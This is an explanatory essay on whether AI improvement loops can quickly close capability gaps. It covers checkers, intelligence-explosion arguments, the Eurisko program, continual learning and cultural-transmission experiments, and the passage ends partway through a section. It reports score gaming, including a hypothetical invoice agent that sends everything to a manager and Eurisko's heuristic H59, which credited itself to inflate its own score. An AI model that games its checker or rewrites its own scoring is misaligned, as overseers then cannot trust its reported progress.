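# Whether simple self-improving methods can rapidly close AI capability gaps

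## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, hold more factual knowledge than any person and write working software, but they are still poor at some things that skilled people do well. A capability gap is an ability that skilled people have and current AI systems lack or have only weakly.

One proposal for closing such gaps is an improvement loop, in which a program changes an AI system, tests the changed version, keeps it if it does better, and repeats. The loop needs no theory of what the missing ability consists of, and once running it may require little beyond computing time. Some people expect improvement loops to supply the missing abilities quickly. Others expect them to stall, either because a missing ability turns out to be many separate hard problems or because the system cannot distinguish good changes from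 bad ones.

The optimistic view goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design better machines than people can. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts how people now connect that prospect with the growing amount of code that AI systems write without supervision.

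### A gap and a loop

Someone who starts work in a company's accounts department asks about everything in the first week. Six months later, they know things the training manual hardly covered, such as which suppliers bill twice by mistake, which manager approves what, and which odd-looking invoices are fine.

A language model in the same job does not develop like that, because its knowledge sits in its weights, which normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that are set during training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights. The model's apparent memory is text in a separate database that it can look up. After six months of handling invoices, the model still starts each session with the weights it had on the first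 day, plus any notes saved for it.

The missing ability is continual learning, in which an AI system gains lasting knowledge and skills while in use, without losing old ones. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called it a huge bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems".

Simply letting the weights change does not solve the problem, because when a network learns something new, the adjustments can overwrite what it learned before, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large models. Letting every conversation change the weights would also allow malicious users to teach the model whatever they liked.

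Suppose the company sets up an improvement loop for its invoice system. The system is an agent, meaning a model that works over many steps with tools, and the code, tools and instructions around the model are its agent scaffold (many papers say "harness"). First, the agent processes 200 old invoices with known correct answers and gets 140 right. A model then reads some of the failures and proposes a change, such as an instruction to check the currency before matching an invoice to an order. The altered agent processes the same 200 invoices, and the loop keeps the instruction if the agent gets 143 right but discards it if the agent gets 139. The next proposal starts from the surviving version. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the procedure into proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying a change, and calls the mechanism that carries out these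 steps the improver.

The checker is whatever decides whether a change is good. The company's checker is a list of correct answers. Others use a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a human, or another model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that "better" has meaning in this field only relative to a checker. They rank checkers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom, and find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with stronger checkers. Researchers seem to choose their problems accordingly. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems, 31 of which ran their loop against a target that a machine can check.

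A poor checker allows gaming the score, which means raising it without doing the task better. If the company's answer list accepts "send to a manager" for any invoice, a loop can reach a perfect score with an agent that sends every invoice to a manager.

### Where a loop stores what it learns

If a loop only revises its current answer, Liu, Feng and colleagues do not count the result as lasting improvement, even if someone saves it. The revision must also change something the system will use again, and such a change can occur in three places.

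The simplest method is to keep a file of notes or skills. The agent writes down that a supplier bills in Swiss francs, or saves short instructions for handling credit notes, and reads them in later sessions. This takes few resources, people can inspect the file, and deleting a bad note undoes the damage. But the model has to find the right note at the right moment, and people disagree over whether a system that consults notes has learned anything.

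The second place is the agent scaffold, the code and instructions that govern how the agent works. The loop rewrites these, and might add a tool that converts currencies or a step in which a second copy of the model reviews every payment above a certain sum. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that an agent can edit its own scaffold, which makes this the most concrete form of a system rewriting itself. Surveys draw the boundaries differently. Liu, Feng and colleagues count memory and skills as part of the scaffold, whereas *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) has separate headings for the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its architecture. It is useful to keep notes separate from the rest of the scaffold because a note adds to what the agent can know, while a scaffold change alters how the agent uses everything it knows.

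The last option is to store gains in the weights, which already hold the model's trained skills. The model then doesn't have to look anything up, but changing the weights brings back the risk of forgetting. Developers reduce this risk by mixing old training material with the new, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones on top. According to Transformer, these extra weights work for small updates but cannot hold a large new skill. Changing weights usually takes a training run, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes a model that edited its own weights without one and became more accurate on problems it had not seen.

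### Three claims that people run together

"The loop works" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

It can mean that the loop yields gains. The log records the invoice agent's score rising from 140 correct out of 200 to 170. This claim is the easiest to support but also the weakest, because the loop used that same score to choose its changes. Some of the changes will have helped by luck, and some may suit only those 200 invoices.

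A stronger claim is that the gains carry over to held-out tasks, which the loop never saw while improving, such as next month's invoices. Under the strict standard in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), nobody may have used these tasks to choose among changes, versions or settings, and the final grader must not share the checker's systematic errors. If a language model judged the changes during the loop and a closely related model grades the final test, the grader can repeat the first model's mistakes. The paper cites a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

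Neither claim implies that the gains make later gains come faster. An agent that gets better at handling invoices doesn't necessarily get better at improving invoice agents. Recursive improvement is an improvement loop whose gains also make the system better at finding the next gain. This requires the gains to reach the improver, the part that reads failures, thinks of changes and decides what to test. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a gain recursive when a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. For recursive self-improvement, such gains must continue from one system to the next.

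A rising curve doesn't show that the improver is getting better, because a loop with an unchanging improver can also produce one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives improvers from early and late in the run the same starting system and budget, then compares how well the systems they build perform on tasks outside the loop. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 22% tested the results of at least two reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, but only four of them compared earlier and later improvers from the same start on the same budget. The other 22 studies may be right, but their results don't show whether the improver got better or merely had a better system to work on.

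People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, meant improvement that expands the capacity to improve as well as performance on tasks, which is close to the definition above. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the term as a common name for AI research that runs without human intervention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the term because its usage is so inconsistent. A loop can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other, since it may run without people and never speed up, or speed up with people still involved at every step.

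### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a loop tries 700 changes and keeps 3% of them, or 21. Each kept change raises the score by 0.5% of its current value. The gains multiply, so the final score is 1.005²¹ times the original, or about 11% higher. Adding the gains would give 10.5%, so compounding contributes very little at this scale.

Suppose next that each kept change is worth 10% less than the one before, because the loop finds the easy improvements first. The gains are then 0.5%, 0.45%, 0.405% and so on, down to about 0.06% for the twenty-first. Together the twenty-one changes give about 4.5%. Running the loop longer adds little, since even an unlimited number of such changes would give no more than about 5.1%.

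Luck also lowers the figure. If the 21 changes are again equal in size, but 7 of them scored well only by chance, the loop's own score still shows a gain of about 11%. The 14 real changes are worth about 7% on held-out tasks.

None of these versions is recursive, because the search itself never improves. In the original example, the loop needs about 33 trials to find each change. If every kept change cut the number of trials needed for the next one by 2%, the first 700 trials would yield about 27 changes instead of 21, and the next 700 would yield about 64. This assumption cannot hold for long, because it would eventually fit infinitely many changes into the first 1,667 trials, although every change takes at least one trial. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for that mathematical case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining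 acceleration" for the milder condition in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

Recursion also adds little when a loop is running out of improvements to find. If each change comes 2% faster and is worth 10% less than the one before, the total gain after 700 trials is 4.8%, compared with 4.5% without the speedup, and the ceiling stays at 5.1%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* centres on the same opposing forces, better AI researchers and diminishing returns.

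### What "rapidly" can mean

One way to measure speed is the share of a gap that closes in a year. Suppose skilled people complete 80 of 100 tasks and an AI system completes 20, a gap of 60 tasks. If a system completes 50 a year later, half the gap has closed. This measure covers one ability at a time and requires a human level for comparison, which is hard to determine for an ability like learning a job over months.

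The other way is to count how many years a gain would have taken at the earlier pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made such an estimate in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio's summary, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. AI R&D acceleration is the part of a speed-up that comes from AI systems doing some of the research.

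The two measures can give different results. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems may improve on AI research benchmarks without improving at the broader tasks that have economic value. In that case, AI could make two years' worth of progress in one year while on-the-job learning stayed about the same. A single new method might also close one gap in a month while barely changing the overall pace of progress.

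The length of a trial also matters. At ten minutes each, one machine gets through 700 trials in under five days. If a trial means watching an agent settle into a job for a month, 700 of them in sequence take 58 years. Running trials in parallel shortens this only to a point, because each kept change is the starting point for the next. How fast progress comes in calendar time is therefore a separate question from how much work each step takes. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate even while each step requires more work than the last, provided that the number of contributors and the stock of shared results grow fast enough.

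### Cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge built up over generations that no individual could have worked out alone. The standard examples are the skills of foragers. To live in the Kalahari, the !Kung San need to know which plants are edible in which season, how to find water, and how to make arrow poison. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the many definitions to four requirements: somebody changes a behaviour or a tool, others learn the change from them, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats to produce further improvements. Meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs don't meet the last requirement, because no meerkat develops the habit further. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the human process to a ratchet, which turns forward but can't slip back.

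An AI improvement loop builds on earlier gains much as people build on skills learned from others, but a computer can copy its gains exactly, while each person has to learn a skill anew. Preserving human skills therefore depends heavily on copying fidelity, the chance that a skill or idea reaches the next learner intact. Researchers study it with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant starts from what the previous one left.

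## Arguments in principle for and against

Most of the dispute over self-improvement loops took place before anyone had a loop worth measuring. Participants based their arguments on what intelligence is, how invention usually proceeds, and what a program can learn from its own output.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

The self-improvement loop that Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with a machine that already outdoes people at all intellectual work. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design it. His argument concerns what happens after the capability gaps have closed, and it leaves open whether a simple method can close them.

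The argument also needs a premise about how large each improvement will be. A machine may be able to design only a slightly better one, and the next improvement may be smaller still. The missing premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

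Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn this into a question about rates of return. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. Applied loosely to AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If k is 0.5, the gains run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds twice the first gain. If k is 1.1, the total has no ceiling, and the gain after 50 further rounds is about 117 times the first.

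The delay between rounds matters as much as k. In the first reactor, at the University of Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If they had all arrived at once, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Similarly, for the same k, an AI system that only has to edit its own code would improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can use its last gain.

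Yudkowsky used k to sort people's positions. In the most pessimistic, returns grow with the logarithm of effort. If a million hours of work produce 6 units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm of a million), adding those 6 units to the effort raises the total improvement only to about 6.000003, so progress effectively stops. In a middle view, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, k is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the whole economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky himself expected k to be far above 1, with short delays.

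He gave three main reasons. Evolution did not need more and more time for each improvement to the brains of human ancestors. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or better brain circuitry, but an AI system could do the equivalent. And psychology suggests that the human mind is far from the best possible design. From this he predicted a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving mind without outside help either gets stuck, as every AI system had by 2013, or takes off. Only a narrow range of such minds would improve slowly and steadily.

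The prediction is hard to check against current loops, because people still supply them with ideas, computing power and better starting models. Nobody had measured k either, as Yudkowsky admitted. He presented the matter as an open problem and asked each side to write down its curve so that people could use historical evidence to rule some out.

### A few methods or many pieces

Hanson first debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, and in 2014 he explained why he remained unconvinced. He uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average. He argued that brains and software both do these tasks by combining specialized modules. A system with a wide range needs thousands of good modules, and a system that is much better at inventing across that range needs about as many modules, but much better ones. Intelligence therefore can't be improved in any single place. A small project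 would have to improve modules faster than the rest of the world, where people already improve them and sell them to one another. Hanson compared believing in a sudden leap to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and imagining that a lone blacksmith will forge it.

He specifically doubted that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go from weaker than a single person to stronger than everybody within weeks. He accepted that machines would probably end up better at nearly all mental tasks and that economic growth might speed up greatly, so his argument doesn't rule out a fast self-improvement loop spread across an industry.

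Applied to capability gaps, Hanson's argument depends on how many separate pieces a missing capability has. If learning a job over months depends on one mechanism that current systems lack, a self-improvement loop might find it. If it depends on several hundred separate habits, such as noticing double bills, knowing whom to ask, and dropping a rule once it has lapsed, the loop has to find and keep each one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a summary of a later interview, Hanson points to research on innovation in general, which suggests that most of it consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones.

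Some of this argument has aged badly. Hanson thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities, and in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. Large language models now learn very different tasks through one training procedure, without anyone writing the modules one by one. The models still rely on many pieces, but they learned them from an enormous quantity of text that people had written. A simple method can still need a vast amount of detail, and much of the detail needed for on-the-job learning, such as which manager approves what, isn't written down anywhere.

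The opposite view is that intelligence, or something near enough, comes from one simple idea. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out this "one algorithm" argument. People tend to discover simple technologies in few steps, and if the technology is valuable, each step should be big. Intelligence seems to have evolved relatively quickly. Perhaps the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go are most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. Perhaps deep learning already is the algorithm, and needs only more hardware and some adjustment. This last possibility would weaken the case for a sudden jump, since adding hardware normally gives continuous progress.

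AI Impacts found the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet sudden jumps are rare. The group measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and it had verified only about five technologies that jumped more than ten years in a single advance. To change its mind, it would want both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. It gives a similar answer to Good's feedback argument, which is that positive feedback is common but very rarely runs fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

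Ten years of progress in one advance is a high bar, though. A gap could close in a year without such a jump if the ability was already improving quickly, or if several ordinary advances arrived close together. The base rate is therefore stronger evidence against a single large jump than against rapid self-improvement over many steps.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a written debate with Yudkowsky that it usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that no small idea with a large effect remains to be found there. The Wright brothers could get ahead with a small team because the first aeroplane had almost no commercial value, so few others were trying to build one. Machine learning, by contrast, is a huge industry whose participants know what better AI would be worth.

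Yudkowsky replied that "a lot of work" may mean 20 or 200 people rather than billions of dollars, and that an invention doesn't always have weaker predecessors that already do much of the same job. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Yudkowsky, objected to using base rates, arguing that someone in 1800 who learned that future bombs would run on unknown physics could not have worked out their power from the history of gunpowder. Rohin Shah, another participant, agreed that new physics would be a reason to set base rates aside, but saw no sign that general intelligence differs that much in kind from what neural networks already do.

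Yudkowsky's 2013 paper objects to such comparisons in general because each side picks the class of past cases that suits it. He wrote that these arguments usually end with someone insisting on their own class and refusing to discuss it further.

Christiano's argument seems strong against the hope that someone will close a gap with one simple trick that thousands of well-paid researchers have overlooked. It is weaker against an automated loop, which can run seven hundred trials with little human effort. But every company gained this ability at once, and loops too will soon exhaust the easy improvements in a popular area.

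### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

AM (Automated Mathematician), an early attempt at recursive improvement, made progress at first and then stalled. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it in the mid-1970s. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for extreme examples". By altering and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and the primes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even.

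Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets and that the program needed new ones for the fields it had opened up. *EURISKO* describes his next program, which stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept so that heuristics could operate on other heuristics. In one run, one heuristic detected that another had often succeeded and generated a more general version of it by replacing "and" with "or" in one of its conditions. The new version was useless, so Eurisko deleted it and generated several heuristics that would have blocked it, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in that position. That heuristic became permanent, which makes this a small but real case of a self-improving program changing how it searches for improvements.

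Eurisko's best-known results came from a wargame called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game. The program proposed fleets, simulated battles, compared winner with loser, and used the differences to write design rules that guided its next proposals. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. Many of its earlier designs had become illegal or useless, but general rules it had learned about the game carried over, including one that favoured nearly extreme solutions.

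About every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results, removed rules he thought wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the tournament rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This was a success for Lenat, whose aim was to win the tournament, but it would have been gaming the score if a navy had used the same rules to plan real ships.

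Eurisko also produced a heuristic that inflated its own score. The program gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, and H59, one of the first it generated, soon reached 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about H59 until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Because heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard, Lenat moved a small core of code to where they could not change it.

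Eurisko's results in mathematics were limited. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. Its attempts to change its own control code always caused bugs. Lenat had also given it the most general methods in AI, such as generating candidates and testing them, or improving a score step by step. Few of these led to useful results, and he found it more efficient to write a specific rule for each new situation.

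Lenat blamed the way the program stored its rules. AM had worked because mathematics and the programming language Lisp fit together unusually well. A small edit to a short Lisp definition, such as replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets, often yields another sensible mathematical idea. Heuristics were long blocks of code, some over a page, and small edits almost always broke them. The success rate recovered only after he split them into many short, labelled parts and cut the average block from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko also needed about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found.

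Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, likewise traced AM's limit to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for new fields. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, "with amazingly simple methods to boot", but that no series of automated super-mathematicians had followed. In 1984 Lenat moved on to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

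Eurisko supports Hanson's view to the extent that its progress depended on a person getting many details right. Its low rate of useful edits may not carry over to newer loops, because a language model can draw on a vast amount of existing code when it proposes a change, instead of editing at random. The problem with H59 can still arise in any loop that can write to its own checker.

### Notes, weights and locked-in mistakes

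The newer dispute is about continual learning in language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that people who want to close this gap with longer contexts and better notes misunderstand the problem. Notes store information, but learning, as he uses the word, also builds new ways of thinking that later learning builds on. His examples are a person who spends twenty years in a career and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from random weights and reached expert level by updating them over many games against itself. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old world expert.

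In one of his thought experiments, Byrnes imagines a field of science unlike anything in a model's training data. The model is given a huge textbook on the field in its context, with no change to its weights. Byrnes thinks it could not understand, criticise and extend the field. In another, human geniuses spend a hundred years sealed in a building and come out with new sciences. He doubts that language models with fixed weights and long contexts would do the same, although he allows that they might match what the people could do in a minute.

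He adds, as a technical reason, that training a model to imitate someone who is learning does not give it the ability to learn. The finished model would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what happens in another system over millions of weight changes. A model that can imitate a person who has studied a subject for a month still can't, in his view, imitate the studying in a way that extends to years of work in a field nobody has described, because the only practical way to find out where a large learning process leads is to run it.

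One simple method is to let the model think, write up its conclusions and train on them. Byrnes grants that this is not an obviously crazy idea and might work a little, but he worries that the model would get worse over many rounds. He argues that some of the conclusions will be wrong, that training will embed them in the weights, and that the model will then reason confidently from them to further errors.

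*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues for having a model keep notes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, and detailed documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, a model can hold a million tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word) and keeps half of that free for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories per task, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer has released a new model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The essay attributes the poor results so far to models being bad at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know. It suggests training them to do this by scoring how well a fresh copy does with the notes.

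This may well be enough for the accounts department, because most of what a new employee learns there is information. The two sides are closer on Byrnes's main point than they appear. *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that under its scheme "the real intelligence gains only happen in the next generation" of models, but it disputes whether a deployed system needs anything more in the months between generations.

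Another reply to Byrnes is that humanity took many generations to get from stone tools to mathematics, with each generation learning what it could and giving the next a better start. A million copies of a model could likewise each gather a week of experience, and the developer could train the next model on the best of it. Byrnes answered that this is the same proposal as a model that retrains itself, with the same risk of locking in mistakes, and that it would soon be clear whether it works.

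The risk depends on where the correction comes from. A developer can train only on the copies' experience that has passed an experiment, a human review or a proof checker. In the accounts department, if the model is wrong about a supplier's currency, the payment bounces, and this corrects the mistake regardless of what the model thought. Byrnes responds that mathematicians built up their subject for thousands of years without proof checkers. This shows that people can get by on weaker checks, but it doesn't show that models can't. His thought experiments don't show this either, because they rest on his own estimate of what a model would do.

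### The arithmetic of retraining

Suppose a model answers each question of some kind correctly 60% of the time, and the developer collects a very large number of its answers and trains the model to imitate them. The model will still be right 60% of the time. Training of this sort rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the data, and this model already matches them because it produced the data.

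Developers often sample in a way that favours a model's likelier answers, and retraining on those samples does change the model. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the sampling squares the odds between them. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, its odds of 1.5 become 2.25, so it is right 69% of the time after one round and 84% after two. But on a question where it starts at 40%, the same two rounds take it to 31% and then 16%. Each round makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, which is the simplest form of Byrnes's locking-in of mistakes.

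Now add a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and 54 of those pass, while 40 are wrong and 8 of those pass. The developer trains on the 62 that passed, of which 87% are right. In general, with a the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong ones:

new odds = old odds × a / b

Here a / b is 4.5, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75 after one round and to about 30 after two, which is a probability of about 97%. Two rounds remove most of the errors even though the checker is far from perfect.

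If the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the same formula predicts that the model will get worse. For example, a checker might accept 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident. The odds of a right answer would then fall by a quarter each round, and the model's accuracy would drop from 60% to 53%, 46% and then 39%.

A checker can also be good on average but bad on some kinds of question. Suppose that each round of training with it multiplies the model's odds of a correct answer by 4.5 on nine questions out of ten, but halves them on the tenth, where the checker shares the model's misconception. After two rounds, the overall score rises from 60% to about 90% and then stays near there. On the tenth kind of question, the model falls from 60% right to 27%, and eventually to almost never right. Anyone who tracked only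 the overall score would see a success. Both sides of the dispute can be right about such a model, because it has improved a great deal while locking in its mistakes.

The step from 87% to 97% depends on the checker making new errors in each round. But a test suite passes the same wrong answers every time, so after the first round those are the only wrong answers left. If it also accepts the same right answers every time, a second round removes nothing, and the model needs a different checker to improve beyond 87%.

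Filtering also can't supply an answer that the model never produces. A model that is right 60% of the time might have a 60% chance on every question, or it might always answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly and never the other 40. In the second case, no filter can raise the score above 60%.

When a model rarely produces the right answer, the result depends largely on the number of samples and the quality of the checker. If the right answer turns up once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 will contain it less than 10% of the time, while a batch of 100,000 should contain it about ten times. The checker described above would pass nine of those ten along with some 20,000 wrong answers, and the developer would need seven such rounds before the model was right more often than not. A proof checker would pass only the ten right answers, so one round could be enough.

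A loop can find solutions that its model would be unlikely to produce in one attempt if the checker can judge partial results. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it will produce the whole solution about once in 100,000 tries. If the checker can confirm each step and the loop starts the next attempt from the last confirmed step, the expected number of tries is ten per step, or 50 in all. A checker can confirm the intermediate results in a formal proof, but there may be no way to confirm them in a new science, because a half-formed concept often can't be used or tested until other people have built on it.

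## Experiments on cumulative culture in people and other animals

Transmission chain experiments test whether improvements accumulate as people pass them on. The first participant works on a task without help. Each later participant gets the same materials and time, plus the previous participant's finished object, written instructions or record of what scored well. Every participant is new to the task, so if later ones do better, the improvement comes from what they received rather than extra practice.

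*Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) describes two experiments in which each participant watched their predecessors for five minutes and then had five minutes to build something. In one, they made a paper plane that had to fly far, and in the other, a tall tower of raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Later participants scored higher than earlier ones in both experiments. In a basket-making experiment, later participants made baskets that carried more rice even when they saw only other people's finished baskets.

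Caldwell argues that one generation of learners can't show accumulation. Someone who watches for five minutes and then beats the first participant may have gained no more than they would have from five extra minutes of building. But if the next person also watches for five minutes and does even better, what they watched was more useful than what the previous person watched.

### A faster wheel without a better theory

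Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in 2019 that tested whether a chain of people can improve a device that none of them understands. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. It spins up more easily with its weights close to the axle, which lowers the moment of inertia, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above and to the right of the axle. But moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

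Seventy students in Lille formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and could see the last two arrangements tried by the previous person in the chain, along with their speeds. Students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels. After the trials, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

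Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that the average speed on a participant's last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed about 73% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. Derex told the magazine that participants "had no clue about why it works", and the average score on the prediction test was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

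The participants still had useful hunches. They mostly tried wheels that were balanced or had their centre of mass in the upper right, where a good wheel should have it. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random". The experiment had no condition with random changes, so it can't show how much the hunches contributed. Even blind search could make some progress here, since the best of 25 random arrangements would on average beat about 96% of the 20,736 possible ones, although nobody reported how fast such a wheel would be.

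In a second condition, participants in 14 more chains also passed on a written theory. Each participant completed the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…" in under 340 characters, and the next participant could read it throughout. Speed rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, though the last participants in these chains did slightly better on the test than those in the chains without written theories.

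Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 got a correct statement about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got both, and 18 got something irrelevant. Those who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on the test questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass, while people who read about the centre of mass showed the reverse. This is probably because neither group tried the wheels that would have taught them about the other factor. Participants without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same uneven pattern.

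With two factors, knowing more about one roughly offset knowing less about the other. In a problem with dozens of factors, one good rule would hardly make up for neglecting the other factors. An agent that saves a partly correct rule in its notes could narrow its own search in the same way.

### Whether understanding really stayed flat

A group in Lyon questioned the prediction test. For every pair of wheels, participants in Lille could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Someone who understood inertia perfectly but believed that the centre of mass had no effect would score 5 out of 10. Without the third option, the same person would have to guess on the other five pairs and average 7.5.

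The Lyon group rebuilt the apparatus and tested people in early 2020. It used a longer test of 24 questions, removed the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding rose along with speed over the generations. The disputed option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it doesn't obviously explain a flat trend. The longer test may have been better at detecting a modest rise.

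Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. One set of chains worked as in Lille, with written theories. In another, the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning partway through. In the third, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Speeds followed the same general trend as in Lille and Lyon, and in all three cities the fourth participants in the chains came close to the maximum under every condition. People's first trials were often slightly slower than the wheels they had inherited, apparently because they wanted to try their own ideas first.

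Högberg and colleagues conclude that the task records only what people do, and they regard social learning and causal reasoning as too intertwined for this experiment to separate. Two participants can choose the same arrangement, one by copying and the other by reasoning, and the speed of the wheel doesn't show which method each one used.

The finding that the wheels got faster has therefore held up better than the finding that understanding didn't improve. But improvement loops rely on a weaker claim, that improvement can happen faster than understanding grows, and this doesn't depend on the disputed test. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories mentioned both factors, yet the wheels in those chains got faster at the usual rate.

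### Inheriting work or carrying on alone

A chain of five people in Lille had 25 trials in total, five per person. The experiment doesn't show whether one person with 25 trials would have done as well.

Later work with a computer game made this comparison possible. Players start with six basic items and combine up to four at a time. Only three of the 209 possible combinations produce anything new. Players can use new items in further combinations. A handle, a sharpened stone and a string make an axe, and the axe yields logs, which players carve into totem poles for points.

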